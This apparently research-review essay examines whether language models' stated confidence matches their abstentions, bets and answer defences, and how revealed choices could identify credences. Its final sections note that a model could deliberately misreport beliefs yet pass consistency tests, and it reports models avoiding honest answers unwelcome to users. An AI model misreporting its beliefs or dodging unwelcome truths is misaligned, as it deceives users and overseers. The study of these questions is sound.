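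- On the first account, the rating is a noisy reading of the evidence that the answer is correct, and the model abstains when the rating is too low.
- On the second, the rating combines that evidence with a separate readiness to commit to the answer, which has nothing to do with whether it is correct.

To separate the accounts, he used token-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence about correctness. He removed the part of verbal confidence that token-probability confidence could predict and tested the remainder, called the residual. He then repeated the test with the two measures swapped. The table gives the median scores.

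| Residual | Predicting the decision | Predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, with the part shared with token probabilities removed | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token-probability confidence, with the part shared with verbal confidence removed | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Kumaran argues that if the first account were right, the residual of verbal confidence would be only measurement noise and would predict neither decisions nor correctness. Because it predicted decisions but not correctness, he favors the second account.

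This argument works only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. Suppose a model overestimates its knowledge of football and underestimates its knowledge of chemistry. Its ratings will be too high for football and too low for chemistry, and it will be too willing to answer football questions and too reluctant to answer chemistry questions. The part of its ratings that is unrelated to correctness will therefore predict its decisions, as Kumaran found. Yet this model has no separate readiness to commit, because it is honestly reporting and acting on mistaken beliefs about its own accuracy.

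Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence. Verbal confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, whichever account is true. The results are encouraging about whether models act on what they report, though, because something beyond the evidence in the token probabilities influences both their reports and their choices.

Measurements inside Gemma 4 31B support this. Just after the model answered, and before anyone had mentioned abstention, a probe predicted whether it would later abstain with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for predicting correctness. Kumaran also built a steering pattern from answers with high and low verbal confidence, then removed the part it shared with a similar pattern for token-probability confidence. Using the remaining pattern to steer toward low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering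 toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained.

In this second steering experiment, Kumaran took the pattern from a stage at which the model had no option to abstain, so the pattern can't simply represent a preference for abstaining, as it could in the first. He ran the experiment in only one model because the patterns for the two kinds of confidence were too similar to separate in Gemma 3.

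### Why confidence can predict abstention but not bets

Differences between models can't fully explain why Pal and colleagues found such a poor match and Kumaran such a good one, because both tested GPT-4o. Pal and colleagues also found good agreement on another task in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the same models that often bet on the wrong side. They challenged the models' answers with remarks such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether the models kept their answers. If choices follow confidence, a model should defend its confident answers more often. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the rate of defending answers always rose with confidence, GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and GPT-4o mini 0.88.

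Other models were less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 with token-probability confidence, and on one set of factual questions it scored −0.89, so it was more likely to abandon an answer the more confident it was. With confidence measured by agreement among repeated answers, its average was 0.59. Telling the model to stick to beliefs it was confident in and be flexible about the others raised the average to 0.75.

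When a model defends its own answer or abstains, the prompt contains no other estimate of whether the answer is correct. The challenge is evidence of a sort, but it is the same for every answer. In the Metaculus bets, the prompt gives a different price for each question, and that price is evidence about the event. The confidence a model reports before seeing the price therefore leaves out information that may affect its bet.

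The studies also use different standards of success. Kumaran's score depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. Suppose a model rates its confidence in four answers at 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and is told to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If it answers only the question it rated at 90%, it gets a perfect score, because it was more confident in that answer than in any it withheld. But it has failed to follow the instruction on the other three questions, which it should also have answered. GPT-4o showed a milder version of this pattern in the experiment with instructed thresholds.

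To choose the right side of a bet, a model must apply a precise threshold that changes with every question. If the price is 0.45, a model that reports 0.44 should take the opposite side from one that reports 0.46. Small reporting errors therefore distort this measure much more than they distort a comparison between very confident and very unconfident answers.

Models also do badly at abstaining when the test requires a precise threshold. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose, as it should, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. But the models did not abstain enough to compensate for the higher penalty, and their average scores fell well below zero on the two benchmarks with the most uncertain answers. Confidence can therefore help predict which questions a model will skip without determining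 how many it skips when the penalty changes.

### Results for more capable models

Most of the evidence that models' actions don't match their stated probabilities comes from models that newer ones have since replaced. The strongest model Pal and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the strongest Yamin and colleagues tested was GPT-5. The closest to a replication with later models is Smolin and Wilder's September 2026 study, which includes bets among its 16 prompts. It covers kidney disease, votes in Werewolf (a game in which players try to identify a secret enemy), and predictions of the results of social science experiments.

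Smolin and Wilder wrote equivalent instructions in three forms. They told a model to act if the probability exceeded one third, or that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet at 2:1 odds. An agent that maximises expected utility should treat these alike. They then described all three with a single rule,

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{act})=\alpha+\beta\,\bigl[\operatorname{logit}(z)-\operatorname{logit}(\tau)\bigr],$$

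where $z$ is the model's estimated credence, $\tau$ is the threshold implied by the instruction, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. A model that followed every instruction exactly would have an $\alpha$ of zero and a very large $\beta$, so that it switched from never acting to always acting as its credence passed the threshold.

The researchers estimated the rule from two forms of instruction and used it to predict decisions under the third. For the most capable models, the predictions remained highly accurate and explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in decisions, even when the third form came from a subject that hadn't been used to estimate the rule. For weaker models, the predictions became significantly less accurate when the form or the subject changed. Strong models also came closer to switching their choices sharply at a particular credence, while weak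 models' choices changed only gradually and erratically.

The capable models' bets therefore followed much the same rule as their other decisions, a better result than Pal and colleagues' findings would suggest. Greater ability explains part of the difference, since weaker models did worse on the same prompts. But the odds in these bets were part of the instructions and gave no information about the patient, the game or the experiment, so the results don't show how the same models would bet against a market price, which can carry such information. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could offer the newest models bets on Metaculus questions, with some prices taken from the site and others drawn at random, and tell the models which were which. If the models' bets matched their earlier stated probabilities only at the random prices, the mismatch at market prices would probably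 be due to what the models learned from those prices.

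## What to infer when a report and a choice disagree

When a model's choices don't match its stated probability, an experimenter may still be able to measure its credence from its choices, but one choice isn't enough. The mismatch could have several causes, and to tell them apart, the experimenter has to offer further choices that the model would make differently depending on the cause.

Suppose a model states a probability of 0.9 for a claim $A$, such as "this bridge opened before 1900." An experimenter offers it a choice between a ticket worth 10 points if $A$ is true and a guaranteed number of points. The model chooses the ticket when the guaranteed amount is below 6 points and the guaranteed amount when that is above 6. If the model values points linearly, its revealed confidence is 0.6. With a credence of 0.9, it would have chosen the ticket over any guaranteed amount below 9 points.

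### Five explanations

- **The report misstates the credence.** The model's credence is 0.6, and it answers "90%" because training has made it sound sure.
- **The choice reflects values.** The credence is 0.9, but the model dislikes risk or values points less if $A$ is true.
- **The offer changed the credence.** It was 0.9 when the model gave its report and fell to 0.6 when the model saw the bet.
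- **The model chose badly.** It has a credence of 0.9 and values points linearly, but it misapplied the payoffs.
- **No single credence lies behind both answers.** The model has one habit for stating probabilities and another for choosing between payments.

A report and a choice can disagree for several of these reasons at once. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues asked six small models for a probability from the evidence alone. In a new chat, they gave each model the same evidence and a decision with payoffs, and asked for both a choice and a probability. When the models answered without reasoning first, the second probability differed from the first by 0.16 to 0.24 after the researchers corrected for random variation, so the payoffs changed what the models reported. Between a quarter and a half of the choices contradicted even the second probability.

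The experimenter can do the same with the bridge. If the model now reports 0.6, the offer changed its stated probability, but if it still reports 0.9, the other explanations remain possible. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a model that gives both answers together may report a number that fits its choice.

The original choice can't show which credence the model holds, since many combinations of credence and utility would explain it. The same problem arises when inferring utilities. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat a model's stated probability of illness as its belief and estimate how heavily it must weigh each kind of error to explain its diagnoses. Suppose a model's threshold for diagnosing an illness is a reported probability of 0.2. If the report is its credence, it treats a missed illness as four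 times as bad as a false alarm. If its credence is 0.4 when it reports 0.2, it treats a missed illness as only 1.5 times as bad.

Asking the model what it values is unreliable, because all the models in that study struggled to describe the weights that explained their decisions.

### How much risk aversion would it take?

Suppose the utility of $x$ points is $x^a$, where a smaller $a$ means more risk aversion. If the credence is 0.9 and the model is indifferent between 6 points and the ticket, then

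$$6^a = 0.9 \times 10^a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{\ln 0.9}{\ln 0.6} \approx 0.21.$$

This is extreme risk aversion. Such a model would be indifferent between a coin flip for 10 points and a sure payment of

$$10 \times 0.5^{1/a} \approx 0.35 \text{ points}.$$

The experimenter can therefore offer the coin flip. If the model prefers any guaranteed amount above about 0.35 points to the flip, risk attitude can account for the whole gap. If it switches near 5 points, it values points linearly, so risk attitude doesn't explain the gap. If it switches at 3 points, $a$ would be about 0.58 and the credence would be $0.6^{0.58}$, or about 0.75, so risk attitude would explain roughly half the gap.

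However, the formula could be wrong. A model that treated 6 points as a pass mark might value a coin flip for 10 points at 5 points, yet value 6 points almost as much as 10. We can check without the formula by offering the model a choice between 6 points for certain and a known 90% chance of 10. If the model is indifferent, its utility for 6 points is 90% of its utility for 10, which is the ratio that a credence of 0.9 requires.

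### Checks with different predictions

The table gives the model's expected switching points under three explanations of the original choice. In the last column, a point is worth one sixth as much if $A$ is true as if it is false.

| Offer to match | Credence 0.9, utility $x^{0.21}$ | Credence 0.6, linear utility | Credence 0.9, points worth less if $A$ is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points if $A$, against a sure payment | 6 | 6 | 6 |
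| Coin flip for 10 points, against a sure payment | 0.35 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 points if $A$, against a known chance of 10 | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 points if not-$A$, against a sure payment | 0.0001 | 4 | 4 |
| 110 points if $A$ and 100 if not, against a sure payment | 109 | 106 | 106 |

The comparison with a known chance removes the effects of risk attitude and of any general tendency to underweight chances, provided the model underweights known and unknown chances equally. A switch at 90% would support the report and suggest that the low sure payment came from how the model compares gambles with certainties. A switch at 60% would count against the report, unless the model avoids bets simply because their chances are unknown.

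Asking the matching question about not-$A$ tests whether the model dislikes unknown probabilities. Suppose the model treats the ticket on $A$ as equal to a 60% chance and the ticket on not-$A$ as equal to a 10% chance. No single probability fits both answers, but a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for $A$ does if the model judges each ticket by the probability in the range that makes it least likely to pay out. The report of 0.9 is then the top of the range. *Revealed Rationality* describes theories of choice that allow this and cites an experiment by Tak and colleagues in which language models showed an aversion to unknown probabilities.

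Varying the size of the prize can't distinguish a utility of $x^a$ from linear utility with a credence of 0.6, because the model switches at 60% of the prize in both cases, whether the prize is 10 points or 10,000. Adding 100 points to every outcome does distinguish them, as the last row shows, if the model considers its total rather than its gain. Changing the kind of prize, for instance from points to a donation, tests for state-dependent values instead, provided the model values both prizes linearly.

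The listed payments may also influence the choice. A model that sees a menu of payments from 1 to 10 points may simply switch near the middle, and a menu from 5 to 10 would then raise its switching point. The experimenter can avoid displaying a price by asking for the lowest payment the model would accept in place of the ticket, then drawing the actual offer at random. If the model names 9 points, the listed payments probably affected its earlier choices. But it may also have multiplied its stated 0.9 by 10, which it doesn't do when choosing from a menu. An answer of 9 is therefore better evidence that the two numerical reports agree than of what guided the choices.

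Finally, the experimenter should repeat every question in fresh contexts and swap the order of the options. The original conflict may be due to chance if the reports range from 0.5 to 0.95 and the switching points from 5 to 9, but chance does not explain it if the reports stay near 0.9 and the switching points near 6.

### Two patterns of answers

Suppose the answers match the middle column of the table, and keep matching it with other prizes, without displayed prices and in fresh contexts. A credence of 0.6 and linear utility then predict every choice, and only the report doesn't fit. Errors in applying the payoffs are unlikely to explain the mismatch. For example, a model that cut every probability by a third would also turn 0.9 into 0.6, but it would value the coin flip at 3.3 points and the ticket on not-$A$ at 0.7.

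Either the report misstates the model's credence or offering this kind of bet reliably changes it. The best way to tell which is to ask for the probability after describing a bet. Checking the report for coherence wouldn't help, since the model may state 0.9 for $A$ and 0.1 for not-$A$ every time.

Suppose instead that the model values the coin flip at 5 points and the tickets on $A$ and not-$A$ at 6 points each. Together the two tickets always pay 10 points, so in expected-utility theory their utilities must add up to the utility of 10 points for certain. The model values the tickets equally, so each has half that utility, and so does the coin flip. But then 5 points and 6 points have the same utility, which is impossible for an agent that prefers more points to fewer.

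No probability fits these choices under any utility function, even one that depends on $A$. The model may be following a rule such as "take the payment if it is a little more than half the prize", which has nothing to do with the bridge. In that case, the figure of 0.6 doesn't measure anything the model believes, and the choices aren't evidence for or against the report of 0.9.

### Do models have stable values?

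These calculations assume that the model values its prizes the same way from one question to the next. Recent studies of stated and revealed preferences test this assumption, mostly with tasks and world events instead of points.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a revealed preference. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles models endorse in general terms with the choices they make in concrete scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that these scenarios are hypothetical too, because the model is only reading about a runaway trolley. By that standard, the 10 points on the bridge are also hypothetical.

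Wang and colleagues therefore made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of a job, such as sorting words alphabetically or writing metaphors. The models usually avoided the longer version more when the work was tedious. In another experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers one task to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

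This is good evidence of stable preferences in capable models, and it suggests a more realistic prize for betting experiments. An experimenter could offer a model a task it likes if $A$ is true and one it dislikes if $A$ is false, then make it do whichever task results. But Wang and colleagues also found that several models had large position biases, favoring an option because of where it appeared. All 20 models strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome to the person asking. Such a model might also avoid a ticket on the claim that a user's business will fail, however likely it thought failure was, in which case the claim would not be ethically neutral in Ramsey's sense.

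Preferences that look stable in one kind of test may have no effect in another. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or enacting different policies. A utility scale fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94.4% of the others on average. The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

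A direct appeal for effort raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%, so the models could have done better work. The promised outcomes could also affect the work, since a promise to fund something harmful made it worse. Measuring a credence requires the model to rank prizes consistently when it chooses between them, and the choices in this study were very consistent. It doesn't require the prizes to make the model try harder, so this result does less damage to the bridge than it first appears to. The result does undermine the further step of using a utility scale from choice questions to describe what the model pursues elsewhere.

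The format of the question also matters. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that models' stated preferences agreed better with their forced choices when the models could give a neutral answer while stating their preferences. When they could also be neutral in the concrete scenarios, many answered "depends" or "equal" so consistently that agreement fell to zero or below. In the bridge example, a neutral option might show that the model has no preference between the ticket and any payment from 6 to 9 points, which would put its report of 0.9 at the edge of what its choices allow. If the model answered "depends" to every offer, its choices would not measure its credence at all.

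Consistency can also change with the role a model plays. *Revealed Rationality* cites an experiment by Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong in which GPT-3.5 made almost perfectly consistent choices when dividing budgets between two goods. It also cites later work by Wen, who found that giving models a profession, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made their choices much less consistent. An experimenter should therefore measure utility and credence under the same role.

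If a prompt tells a model to bet as a particular user would, the experimenter can't assume that the model attributes a fixed utility function to that user. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models what a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, $20 should compensate them for swapping the first for the second. The models' answers suggest that no single utility function can faithfully summarise such judgments. These are opinions about people, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are unstable.

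### Should the choices settle it?

The worked case and these studies suggest the conditions under which choices identify a credence:

- One probability and one utility function fit the choices, including some that the experimenter didn't use to estimate them.
- The model values each prize equally whether or not $A$ is true, or the experimenter knows the difference.
- The offer gives the model no information about $A$, and the model can't affect whether $A$ is true.
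- The model counts each bet once, whichever way $A$ turns out.
- The answers stay much the same across fresh contexts and rewordings.

If all of these hold and the revealed confidence is 0.6, people who define credences by choices will say that the model's credence is 0.6 and its report is wrong. The choices have passed tests that they could have failed, whereas the model can state any number without consequence. The 0.6 also predicts the prices the model will accept, which anyone who lets it trade needs to know. *Revealed Rationality* adds some support by proving that once a set of choices satisfies the right axioms, no further test of the same choices can show them to be irrational. Andrews adds that the probability and the utility behind such choices could both still be terrible.

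Others treat a choice as one piece of evidence alongside reports and other behavior. Smolin and Wilder combine all of these to estimate a single degree of belief, but their method assumes that a model's stated probability equals its degree of belief on average, so it can't settle a consistent gap between reports and bets. If a model regularly stated 0.9 but bet as if its probability were 0.6, the method would estimate a belief near 0.9 and treat the bets as evidence of an unusually high threshold for accepting the ticket. An experimenter who trusts the bets instead could fit the same answers by keeping the threshold fixed and estimating a lower belief.

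Smolin and Wilder also suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. On this view, 0.9 and 0.6 may both be rough translations of one state, and neither is its true value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using revealed-preference tests as "diagnostics of a trained system", because the results vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject.

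The choices are most trustworthy for predicting what the model will do with similar payoffs, and less so for predicting what it will tell a user or assume in a plan. What the model says and assumes in those settings may support its report, and a few consistent bets shouldn't automatically outweigh that evidence.

### What can survive every check

Even when a report agrees with a set of choices, it may not be the model's belief. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues prove that their two tests cover everything that can be learned about a stated belief from reports, choices and outcomes when the experimenter knows nothing about the model's utility. A model passes if some nearly rational agent with that belief could have produced the same data. They compare passing to failing to refute the report, and note that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately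 misreporting.

These tests could miss the disagreement over the bridge. Suppose a model exaggerates every credence it reports by a fixed rule that preserves their order, so that it always reports 0.6 as 0.9. Its reports still contain the same information as its credences, and the exaggerated numbers will fit its decisions if we assume a suitable utility function. Only an experimenter who knows or has measured the model's actual utility function can detect the exaggeration.

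State-dependent values can go undetected even then. The last two columns of the table are identical, so we can't use those offers to distinguish a model with a credence of 0.6 from one with a credence of 0.9 that values points less if $A$ is true. Even a new kind of prize may not reveal the difference, as with Mr. Smith and his wife's operation. Yamin and colleagues make a related assumption, that a model's utility doesn't vary with the description of the case. Without it, a suitable utility could explain any behavior without attributing beliefs to the model.

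Training can also make a model good at betting questions without changing how it chooses in general. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained small models to keep their original probabilities and choose the actions those probabilities implied. After training that included written reasoning, Qwen3.5 4B and 9B contradicted their stated probabilities in fewer than 2% of decisions when the payoffs took a form used in training. On whole classes of payoff left out of training, such as bets and trades, both models made more errors than their untrained versions did when prompted to reason step by step.
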